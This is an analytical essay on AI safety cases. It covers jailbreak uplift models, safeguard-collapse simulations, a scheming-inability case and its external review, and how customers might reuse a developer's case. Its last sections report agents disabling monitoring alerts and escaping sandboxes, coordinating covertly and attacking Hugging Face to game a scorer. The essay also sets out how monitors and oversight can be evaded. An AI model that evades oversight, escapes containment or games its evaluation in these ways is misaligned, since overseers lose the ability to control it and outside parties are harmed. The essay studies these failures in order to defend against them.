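- $E(r)$, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, which comes from the safeguard evaluation

The uplift $U$ is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

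$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$$

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average probability of success over all the lengths of time that novices might invest:

$$R(A_{\text{none}}) = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

$$R(A_{\text{post}}) = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The first of these integrals is equation 2 in the paper, which has $p_{\text{pre}}$ in place of $p_{\text{none}}$. This is almost certainly a slip, because Clymer and colleagues define $p_{\text{none}}$ and then never use it. The printed version would make the unsafeguarded assistant the baseline. Safeguards in this model can only slow a novice down, so the uplift could never be above zero, and every assistant would pass.

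The last equation brings in the result of the safeguard evaluation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, $r$ requests take a novice $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the same requests take $E(r)$ days longer but give the same chance of success, so the safeguards in this model protect people by making attackers give up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a novice makes three requests a day and needs 90 answers, which takes 30 days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 4% for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get all 90 answers by a factor of ten.

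Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The model therefore assumes the same number of attempts with or without the assistant, which would underestimate the risk if more people try after hearing that an AI can help. Another is that attempts are independent, but a jailbreak that one person posts online helps others. A third is that a novice wants a fixed number of answers per day and gains little from more.

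### Whether the test matches the live service

Two claims in the safety case link the red team's results to the public product. The first is that the safeguards in the test are a conservative proxy for those in the live service, and the second is that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment.

The evidence for the first claim is that the tested and live safeguards differ in only one way. The live service retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, while the test also retrains them as soon as a red-team member has had three requests fulfilled. This makes the tested safeguards stronger, but without it a red-team member with a working method could get through the whole list of requests before the next daily update, whereas experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong and a novice can use 30, the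 live service may give out 30 answers before it patches a jailbreak that the test patched after three. The test would then overstate the protection, and the same mistake would distort the uplift model.

In practice, the differences are larger and developers often introduce them after testing. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind it to let more harmless requests through. Users had good reason to want this, but a narrower classifier may be easier to get past than the broad one that was red-teamed, so the developer has to test again. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards after UK AISI's jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. Other testers confirmed that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks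 they had already found, but that check doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one.

The requests also have to be representative. Xander Davies, who co-wrote the safety case, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Developers had put far more work into guarding against the biological category. If a developer tested biological requests and used the result in a case about another harm, the case could overstate how long a jailbreak takes by a factor of 30.

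On the second claim, that the model behaves the same way in testing and deployment, Clymer and colleagues say the two settings are similar enough that a dramatic difference would have only three plausible causes, and they argue against each. A rare flaw in the model is unlikely to show up just when someone is seeking this kind of help. Anyone able to plant hidden behaviour in the training data would have little reason to help novices. And a model that fakes good behaviour under test would need goals that fit with helping novices cause mass harm, as well as the skill to keep faking throughout safety testing.

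The point about skill has held up least well. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's deception tests, GPT-5.5 expressed suspicion of being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Those tests didn't measure refusal of misuse, and recognizing a test is very different from faking good behavior during it. But a model could distort the red team's measurements without having bad goals. If it refuses more readily when it suspects a test, the red team's times will be longer than a real attacker's.

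### When all the safeguards stop working at once

New jailbreaks appear after release, when far more people are looking for them. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly fall to a universal jailbreak:

1. The simulation starts misuse attempts at random times.
2. Until the day of the collapse, each attempt's chance of success grows along the slow curve, $p_{\text{post}}$.
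3. On that day, the simulation works out how long a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant would have needed to reach the same chance of success.
4. From that point the attempt continues along the faster curve, $p_{\text{pre}}$.
5. The simulation weights each attempt by the probability that the novice is still trying, adds up the expected harm and converts it to a yearly rate.

Averaged over many runs with the example parameters, risk rises quickly after the collapse and crosses the threshold about three months later. It does not jump at once because most novices still have weeks or months of work ahead of them. (The published pseudo-code seems to count the progress made before the collapse twice. If the code behind the plot does the same, the real interval under these parameters is somewhat longer.)

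What the developer can claim is that if every safeguard fails on a given day, the expected yearly harm from novices on pathway Y stays below the threshold for about three months after that day. This holds under three assumptions:

- With its safeguards defeated, the assistant behaves like the version that never had any.
- How fast a novice's chance of success grows depends only on what that chance currently is and on which assistant is available.
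- The jailbreak does not change how many attempts people make, or when.

The first assumption is safe enough as a worst case. The second is doubtful for a novice who has done everything else and lacks only one answer that the assistant kept refusing to give. That person could succeed within a day of the collapse, but the simulation treats them like anyone else with the same chance of success. The third is the weakest, because news of a universal jailbreak might well attract people who had not thought of trying. If risk rose linearly from zero to the threshold over three months, three times as many attempts would make it reach the threshold in one month, leaving the developer no time to spare.

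Even if all three assumptions hold, attacks may still succeed in the interval. Risk rises throughout it, and the developer promises only that expected harm will stay at a level it had already decided to tolerate. The simulation also ends before the safeguards are restored. Restoring them would slow the attackers again, but the attackers would keep whatever they had learned by then.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month response is short enough. Under C2.1, however, the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves two of the three months to notice the collapse. A footnote describes the month as covering both noticing and fixing, which would be safer but is harder to promise. Continuous red-teaming should reveal a public jailbreak well within two months, but it would have been much less likely to reveal Anthropic's contractor gap, which lasted eleven months.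 The simulation therefore gives C3 some support, provided somebody finds out in time, because switching off the safeguards has much the same effect as defeating them.

### Fast harms, invented numbers and a reluctant developer

The interval is three months because the imagined harm would take a novice months of work. Clymer and colleagues say that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are probably such cases. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and breaking into one weakly protected company is not a large-scale harm. Still, when an agent can carry out dozens of steps by itself, the number of requests a person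 makes per day is a poor measure of how fast an attack is moving.

For harms like these, the developer needs either safeguards that hold without repair or a response within hours. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. These measures only help with jailbreaks that somebody reports.

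The method is also limited by uncertain inputs. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month figure arbitrarily. A real developer would have to ask experts how many people attempt mass harm each year and how long they persist, and the experts would have few cases to learn from. The developer could run the simulation with a range of values and plan for the shortest plausible interval. But if it makes a cautious choice at every step, the developer may find unacceptable risk for nearly any assistant, which Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf". The method seems more useful for finding which numbers the conclusion depends on than for showing that risk is below a particular threshold.

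Finally, someone at the company has to decide to act. The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 is one example of how that can go. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and US officials soon learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Its order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

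AI Central's *Grounded* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that requests to the model were returning errors by 9:59 pm. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on 1 July. A developer can therefore cut access within hours and deploy a better safeguard within a month, at least if it serves the model itself.

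But Anthropic cut access because the government ordered it to. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In terms of the uplift model, Anthropic was arguing that the jailbreak reduced $E(r)$ but added almost nothing to $U$, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. This argument may well have been right. Anthropic says government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

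But a developer facing a serious jailbreak could make the same argument, and would have the same commercial reasons to believe it. C2.1 says that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of identifying the risk, so the deadline doesn't apply while the developer disputes the risk. The claim would be stronger if the developer set the threshold and the method of estimating risk before release, and if someone with no stake in sales decided when the threshold was in danger of being crossed.

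## A claim that rests on the developer's own oversight, and its reuse by a customer

The developer in the misuse case is invented, but Google DeepMind has published a safety case about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in spring 2025. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) argues that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, while the company uses it internally. The paper calls this an inability argument, the kind that should depend least on the setting. But one of the argument's premises is that the company's ordinary oversight of its staff works and would also work on an AI, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight.

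### Stealth, situational awareness and default oversight

The top-level claim is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if its aims conflicted with the developer's. Phuong and colleagues support it with two claims:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
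2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness has three parts: knowing how companies typically train, deploy and oversee language models, using that knowledge to reach a goal, and looking for more information about the present deployment. If *S* means that the model has enough stealth and *A* that it has enough awareness, the argument is:

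$$\text{severe harm} \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } A), \qquad (\text{not } S) \text{ or } (\text{not } A)$$

It follows that the model can't cause severe harm. The logic is valid, and the conclusion seems to hold even if the tests underrated the model's stealth, because the model's lack of awareness would still be enough.

The high bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues assume that humans under default oversight, a company's ordinary supervision of its staff, cannot cause severe harm, on the grounds that such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They also assume that AI agents will be under oversight at least as strong and that agents resemble employees in the ways that matter. An agent would then also need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm.

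For the second claim, the model took five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In one stealth test the model has to cover its tracks, and in another it has to get forbidden content past a monitoring classifier. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, which is whether the model recognises that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task.

### What "internal deployment" leaves open

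*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using Assurance 2.0 with its defeaters and countercases. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. The team then checked the logic step by step, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three countercases. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim at the start and could comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers had only published documents, so something they report as missing may exist inside the company.

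The reviewers found the setting badly underspecified. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. They couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what tasks, with what permissions or under whose supervision. An error in one research team's experiment is far easier to contain than an error in an update to Chrome, so the same claim could be fairly modest or extremely ambitious.

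Phuong and colleagues also did not describe the system's parts and how they interact. The reviewers did, identifying eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, the software that assembles the prompt and the person who approves the work. Google DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model. The other ten matter because they can supply what the model lacks. If an engineer puts internal security documents into the prompt, the model no longer has to discover how the company monitors it. If the surrounding software lets an agent chain together many harmless-looking steps, a monitor that examines one step at a time may miss the harmful sequence. A single deployment could therefore weaken both halves of the argument, leaving neither as a backup for the other.

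The case covers "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months, but Phuong and colleagues don't tie this validity period to anything measurable. Meanwhile, their company is trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, because customers want that. The reviewers asked for a statement of which observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

The case doesn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers assumed it meant a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They were also unsure whether anyone had used the case to decide on a deployment or whether it was research. If it was research, several of these gaps are forgivable.

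The reviewers praise the case by Phuong and colleagues for its clear top-level claim and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good. They call the tests thoughtful and commend the decision to publish them for others to use. They also find the case more open about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. This gave them far more to review than a bare statement that the model was safe.

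Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model does badly at the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in a real deployment.

### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the oversight premise

Phuong and colleagues label their evidence about default oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph that they describe as an intuitive analogy, with no threat modelling or examples, so they looked for counter-examples.

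On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the harm came through a privileged route and the usual checks failed to stop it, even though nobody in either company had to deceive a supervisor.

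These examples fit the premise imperfectly because both were accidents, while the premise concerns people or systems that mean harm. A saboteur with the same access could presumably do on purpose what a colleague did by mistake, though it is harder to count on the checks failing than to make a mistake when they happen to fail. Knight Capital's loss is also less than half the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. The case of Société Générale, which they mention only in passing, seems closer. A junior trader at the French bank deliberately hid enormous unauthorised positions, and the bank lost €4.9 billion closing them in 2008. It is unclear whether his stealth was "top human-level", since Phuong and colleagues don't define the term precisely.

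None of this happened at Google, and Google's controls may well be better. But defending the claim on that basis changes its premise from "humans under default oversight" to "humans under Google's oversight", and a reviewer would then need to see what that oversight consists of.

The step from humans to AI agents introduces further defeaters, several of which Phuong and colleagues listed but left unresolved. An agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. It has more opportunities to cause harm than one employee and can produce more code than people have time to read. A company may also supervise it less closely to save money. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to an environment with specific oversight mechanisms and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are absent. That repair is sensible for internal use, but it would also make explicit that the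 safety case never applied to anyone outside Google.

### A fictional customer tries to reuse the case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report a twelve-week trial that included such a customer. They mainly wanted to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand what they approve, and used the customer as a worked example. Barrett and Bloomfield had also taken part in the external review, so the trial isn't an independent check on the review's conclusions.

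The customer, RobotCorp, is a fictional company that makes robots that share a workspace with people, such as in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software faster and more cheaply. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so a team of four, playing safety experts and decision-makers, had to address only the new risks. Engineers in other industries routinely build on a supplier's safety case for a component they buy, and the team investigated whether Google DeepMind's case could be used in the same way.

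RobotCorp could not reuse the developer's claim for three reasons, the first of which is scale. RobotCorp counts a loss above $10 million, or a single death, as unacceptable. The reviewers' reading of "severe harm" starts at $1 billion, a hundred times as much. Even a proof that the model cannot cause a billion-dollar disaster would not rule out a robot crushing someone's hand.

Open defeaters were another obstacle. The case was unsound as it stood, and a customer can't repair a supplier's argument without the supplier's evidence.

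The most fundamental reason was that RobotCorp would get the model without Google's reviewers, monitors or access controls. Google DeepMind had made its claim about its own facilities, where it could assume that certain oversight existed and was good enough. Barrett and colleagues therefore say the supposed inability case was arguably a control case.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let *s* be the model's stealth, and *o* the stealth it would need to get past the oversight at a particular company. The two companies need different things to be true:

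$$s < o_{\text{Google}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s < o_{\text{RobotCorp}}$$

Even if Google DeepMind's tests measure *s* perfectly, the second inequality can be false while the first is true if RobotCorp's oversight is weaker than Google DeepMind's. With no oversight, the model would need no stealth. Clymer and colleagues wanted an inability argument to hold even after every restriction is removed, and the argument about stealth does not meet that standard.

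The argument about situational awareness, by contrast, could in principle transfer, because a model that understood too little about its circumstances to carry out a covert plan anywhere would be as limited at RobotCorp as at Google. But the evidence for this part of the case is weak, and the tests covered single sessions. RobotCorp's agent would read the codebase, its history and perhaps a description of the review process, and it might keep notes between sessions. It could learn a good deal about its situation just by doing its job.

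A true inability case, which assumes nothing about oversight, would be very useful to customers, but the trial team doubts that one will remain possible for the most capable models. The team cites the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A convincing argument that a model's aims are safe in every setting would be just as useful, but the team knows of none.

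### The redrawn system boundary

Since the model's safety case was of little use, the team drew a larger boundary and argued about RobotCorp's whole way of making software with the agent. Inside the boundary are:

- the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, with its supporting software ("scaffold") and permissions
- the checks on code that it writes
- physical protections on the robots
- monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems

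The model as Google supplies it stays outside, together with the internet and RobotCorp's corporate functions. RobotCorp relies on these without vouching for them.

The new top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team allotted half of this risk to harm involving human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. It left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it did not write. Scheming could cause harm through product code or through the agent's actions on other systems, such as finance. The draft allots the full 1 in 40,000 to product code, which leaves nothing for the other route, so the allocations can't work as they stand. The team says it has not yet set the final ones.

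RobotCorp's draft at first inherited the assumption that oversight good enough for people is good enough for an AI. The team withdrew it because nobody had attached a number to it and no measurement could count against it. In its place the team put a measurable target: the checks must catch at least a proportion *E* of the sabotaged changes that testers plant. It assumes an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the entire review process. Five measures are supposed to achieve this:

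- Software blocks any change that doesn't trace back to an approved requirement.
- Several different tools examine the code in an environment that the agent can't alter.
- A further analysis searches the agent's whole history for an attack split across several changes.
- Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation.
- If staff confirm scheming, they suspend the agent and pull its code from every build.

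The team hasn't set a value for *E*. To get an idea of what might be necessary, suppose that a scheming agent makes one sabotage attempt in the three months, and that it hurts someone only if both the code checks and the robot's physical protections fail. If each fails independently one time in 200, the chance of harm is:

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025 = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

This uses up the allowance exactly. To show with 95% confidence that the code checks miss no more than one attempt in 200, testers would have to plant about 600 sabotaged changes, and the checks would have to catch every one. The requirement becomes stricter if the agent tries more than once. Physical protections do little against a purely financial loss, such as a $10 million product recall.

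RobotCorp doesn't exist, so it has gathered none of this evidence, and the team marks nearly every item for the new controls as still to be gathered. The draft keeps the old inability argument as extra support, although 11 of the 18 defeaters in the team's summary table target it. The team expects to delete that argument.

### Three months, with revalidation after every change

The three-month claim covers the agent and any updates to it, including updates nobody has seen yet. In the words of the trial report, the three months are "a period through which the claim is kept current". The team ties the claim to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions, and RobotCorp has to repeat its validation if any of these changes. Until the new version passes, the agent may propose changes but can't merge them into the main codebase.

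Falling back to proposals is a good design because engineers can keep using the agent while they test it, but it covers only product code. An updated agent that has lost its merge rights could still misuse other systems it can reach, and the draft has no equivalent restriction for those systems.

Revalidation could also take a lot of time. If two people each had to spend 15 minutes on every one of 600 planted changes, the review alone would take 300 person-hours, and RobotCorp would have to repeat it after each new model version. A company facing that much work would be tempted to call some updates too small to count. RobotCorp would also need to know when an update had happened. It controls its scaffold and permissions, but its supplier controls the model, so the rule works only if the supplier identifies each version and announces changes in advance.

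The claim is about harm "over the next 3 months", but the team measures harm over the lifetime of the products. The claim is most sensibly read as covering all harm from code written in those three months, however late the harm occurs. Suspending the agent does not remove code already running in a customer's factory. After a confirmed detection, RobotCorp would audit every shipped version that contains the agent's work and recall products if the audit failed. The team counts any harm these steps would not prevent as residual risk.

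### From a deployment decision to a gate review

With so much evidence missing, the team could not recommend deployment, so it changed the decision that the safety case had to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would now decide at a gate review, a checkpoint in the project, whether to keep paying for controls and evidence. The safety case for this decision only has to show that a good argument for deployment could exist if the controls work as planned. The decision to deploy would come at a later gate.

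Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for their method, which made an infeasible argument feasible by changing both the system and the decision. They say that companies often reframe decisions in this way. Doing so is better than approving the agent on an argument borrowed from its developer. But most of the new feasibility comes from asking an easier question, and the trial doesn't show that RobotCorp could ever justify deployment. Barrett and colleagues admit that they did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity. A head of product development would want that comparison first, since the controls might cost more than the agent saves.

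The trial also showed how much a customer has to discover for itself. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on human insiders, it found that it had overlooked several routes to harm, such as the agent manipulating employees or giving a malicious employee new skills. Google DeepMind is in a much better position to compile a list of these routes, and every customer could use it.

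### Assumptions of use in other industries

As a remedy, the trial team proposes that AI developers supply each model with a safety case that treats the model as a component. It would state the assumptions of use, which are the conditions a customer must meet for the developer's claim to hold. It would also describe known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and give capability results for an identified version so that customers can judge how strong their own controls need to be. Suppliers in several older industries already do roughly this.

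IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical process. A supplier who sells a component as compliant provides a safety manual that describes what the component does, how it can fail and the limits on its use. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, needs this information to assess the whole system's safety.

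Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. A chip maker often designs a part before knowing which car it will go into. Under the standard, such a part is a safety element out of context, and the chip maker can make assumptions about the surrounding car, such as that another component cuts the power within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal. The carmaker later has to check each assumption against the real car. If the real cut-off takes 80 milliseconds, somebody must change the chip or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

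EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, adds a useful rule for long supply chains. A supplier's safety case lists its safety-related application conditions. Anyone who relies on that case must either show that these conditions are met or pass them on to the next user as conditions of their own safety case.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, shows the limits of writing assumptions down. The vendor's "security target" lists assumptions about the environment, for example that administrators are trustworthy and that the equipment is in a locked room. Evaluators accept these as true without testing them. The vendor may not make such assumptions about the product's own behavior. If the administrators are dishonest, the certificate is still accurate but doesn't protect the buyer.

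Under the Common Criteria rule, Google DeepMind could have assumed that "two engineers review every change", but it would have had to show that "the model is bad at hiding sabotage". RobotCorp can check an assumption of use such as "someone other than the person who prompted the agent reviews every change before merging". An assumption such as "the customer applies default oversight" would be useless, since no customer could tell whether it complied.

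The comparison with components is imperfect because a chip behaves in much the same way in any car that meets its assumptions, whereas a model's behaviour can shift with a few lines of text. A developer can state a component's failure rate only if it can say what the component will be used for, and a coding agent may be asked to do almost anything. Assumptions of use for a model would therefore have to be narrower than customers would like, perhaps covering one type of agent with a fixed set of tools. Even a narrow document would have saved RobotCorp some of its twelve weeks.

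### When another company hosts the model

An assumption of use presumes two parties, a supplier and a customer. When a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, some conditions also depend on that company.

Developers' control over models that others host came up in the UK Parliament on 13 October 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on one of that day's panels. According to a Polish news report, TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, two of the companies' representatives described how they would respond to a warning from the British intelligence agencies or UK AISI. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company could halt a model's training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith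 of Anthropic said his company would take a model off the market if there were convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their ability to switch off a model depends on who is providing it, and Duff Gordon acknowledged that OpenAI does not always control models that others host.

This affects safety cases that rely on withdrawal, such as the expanded cyber template with its one-day limit for shutdown. If a cloud company with a copy of the weights has to act first, it may be willing to help, but the developer's own promise to withdraw the model doesn't show that. The developer also needs evidence about the company, such as a contract with a deadline and the record of a drill in which the company stopped the model. Where the developer can't get such evidence, it should leave that channel out of the claim.

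RobotCorp's plan is stronger in this respect because the company can suspend its own agent and quarantine the agent's code without help from Google or a cloud company. A customer with a serious safety risk should probably always have its own off switch.

### Who should have to show that a condition holds

The party best placed to get the evidence should usually have to provide it. RobotCorp can show that its engineers review every change, which Google can't do. Google can test Gemini for stealth far more thoroughly than RobotCorp, and it knows when the model changes. Cases are harder when the responsible party can't meet a condition or nobody can verify it. The table gives some invented examples for a coding agent.

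| Condition | Who can provide evidence | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer reviews every change | The customer | Let the agent propose changes but not merge them |
| The model stays the same unless the supplier gives notice | The developer and the host | Treat the model as unvalidated, or use a fixed version |
| The customer's scaffold adds no dangerous abilities | Both together: the customer knows the scaffold and the developer knows the tests | Test the complete agent, or restrict its tools |
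| The host can stop the model within an hour | The host | Drop withdrawal from the argument and rely on the customer's own off switch |

A developer could object that it doesn't know what millions of customers will build. It could add that RobotCorp chose to put the agent's code into machines that work beside people, and would profit from it. If the developer had to answer for every such choice, it might refuse to sell to makers of safety-critical products. This objection has some merit, and for some uses refusal may be right. A developer that hasn't tested its model for robot software can say so and exclude that use.

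But a developer can write conditions with very little effort and use them to shift blame. It could require every customer to have two experts read each line of generated code, knowing that hardly any will. The contract would be in order even though the condition was almost never met. A developer that argues for general release should therefore have to show, perhaps with surveys or audits, that ordinary customers can meet its assumptions of use and mostly do. If they don't, it should build the control into the product or stop relying on it. Building in the control also takes less work overall, because one developer can do once what thousands of customers would otherwise each have to attempt, many of them without safety engineers.

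Customers who can't verify a developer's evidence need someone to do it for them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) names independent verification of safety claims, the power to stop a model, and liability as gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a regulator able to require such verification and to suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Liability would encourage developers to write conditions that customers can meet, as long as courts don't accept an impossible condition as a defence. It would not help much after a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

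Under the railway rule, RobotCorp could pass unmet conditions on to the car factory that buys its robots, and the factory could pass them on to its staff as safety instructions. This is reasonable for "keep the emergency stop within reach", but it makes no sense for "the code contains no hidden sabotage", which a worker standing next to the robot can neither check nor do anything about. If no company in the chain can show that such a condition holds, the agent should not have merge rights. RobotCorp would lose some productivity, but granting those rights would put its customers' workers at physical risk for RobotCorp's benefit.

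## When the model itself can make a deployment condition false

In most of the failures described so far, people made a deployment condition false by misconfiguring a test environment, editing a system prompt or switching off a classifier. But a model that can write and run code may be able to make some conditions false by itself. To check those conditions, the developer also has to assess what the model can do.

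Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the step of justifying deployment assumptions to claims that don't depend on how the AI systems behave. Their example is that outsiders will not steal the weights "without meaningful assistance from AI systems". Whether this is true depends on the outsiders' abilities and the developer's security, so an outside firm can test it by trying to break in, without knowing anything about the model. A theft that the model helps with doesn't count against the claim. The developer deals with that possibility later, along with everything else the AI systems might do.

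An author who leaves out the qualification can badly misjudge the risk. Suppose configuration mistakes have opened an agent's sandbox (the isolated virtual computer where its commands run) to the internet in 1% of runs, and the model misused internet access in 1% of the test runs that had it. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one run in 10,000, which is right if sandboxes open only by accident. But if the model looks for a way out in exactly the 1% of runs in which it would misuse the access, and finds one half the time, the risk is about one run in 200, fifty times the first estimate, because the model is a shared cause of both failures.

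### Sorting conditions into independent and model-dependent

An author can sort conditions by imagining that a much more capable model, which is trying to make the condition false, replaces the original and nothing else changes. If the condition is then less likely to hold, it is model-dependent, and the evidence for it has to include evidence about the model. Otherwise, it is independent of the model.

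Many conditions turn out to be a mixture:

| Condition | What people decide | What the model can affect | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the agent can't reach the internet | Which services and connections the sandbox has | Whether a flaw in one of them becomes a way out | Supervised attempts by this model to get out |
| Monitoring: the developer notices misconduct | Whether a monitor runs on this workload | Whether the misconduct looks suspicious | Staged misconduct, including by a model that knows it is being watched |
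| Permissions: the agent can change only its own project | Which rights staff grant | Whether the agent acquires rights nobody granted | Tests in which extra rights are within reach |
| Human review: a person approves every change | Who reviews, and whether software blocks unapproved changes | What the reviewer sees and how convincing it is | How many faults planted by the model reviewers catch |

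An auditor can use inventories and records to check the conditions that people decide, but the model may have some influence even over these. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. The condition "the monitor is running" is therefore independent of the agents only if they can't edit the monitor.

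Permissions can also go wrong in ways that testing did not reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks, then pausing their access when the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring, and gave users more visibility and control. The people who granted the original permissions had made a reasonable decision about a model they did not yet know well.

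A condition can also change category as models become more capable. The isolation of a sandbox is in practice independent of a model that can barely program, because the model couldn't break it. But if a model can find unknown software flaws, the statement "the sandbox has no internet access" contains a hidden inability claim that the model can't find a way out of this sandbox. An author who copies the statement from the weaker model's safety case into the more capable model's is therefore making a much stronger claim.

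### The isolation premise in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards because the company wanted to know what the models could do. OpenAI relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and, for most tasks, separate from one another. The sandboxes shared one internal service that agents could use to install software packages, and this service had limited internet access.

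Both isolation premises failed. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

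The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents on the board usually had tasks that were impossible as set. Many already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. The broken tasks gave a persistent model a reason to attack its sandbox, but few authors would think to list "the tasks are solvable" among the conditions for safe testing.

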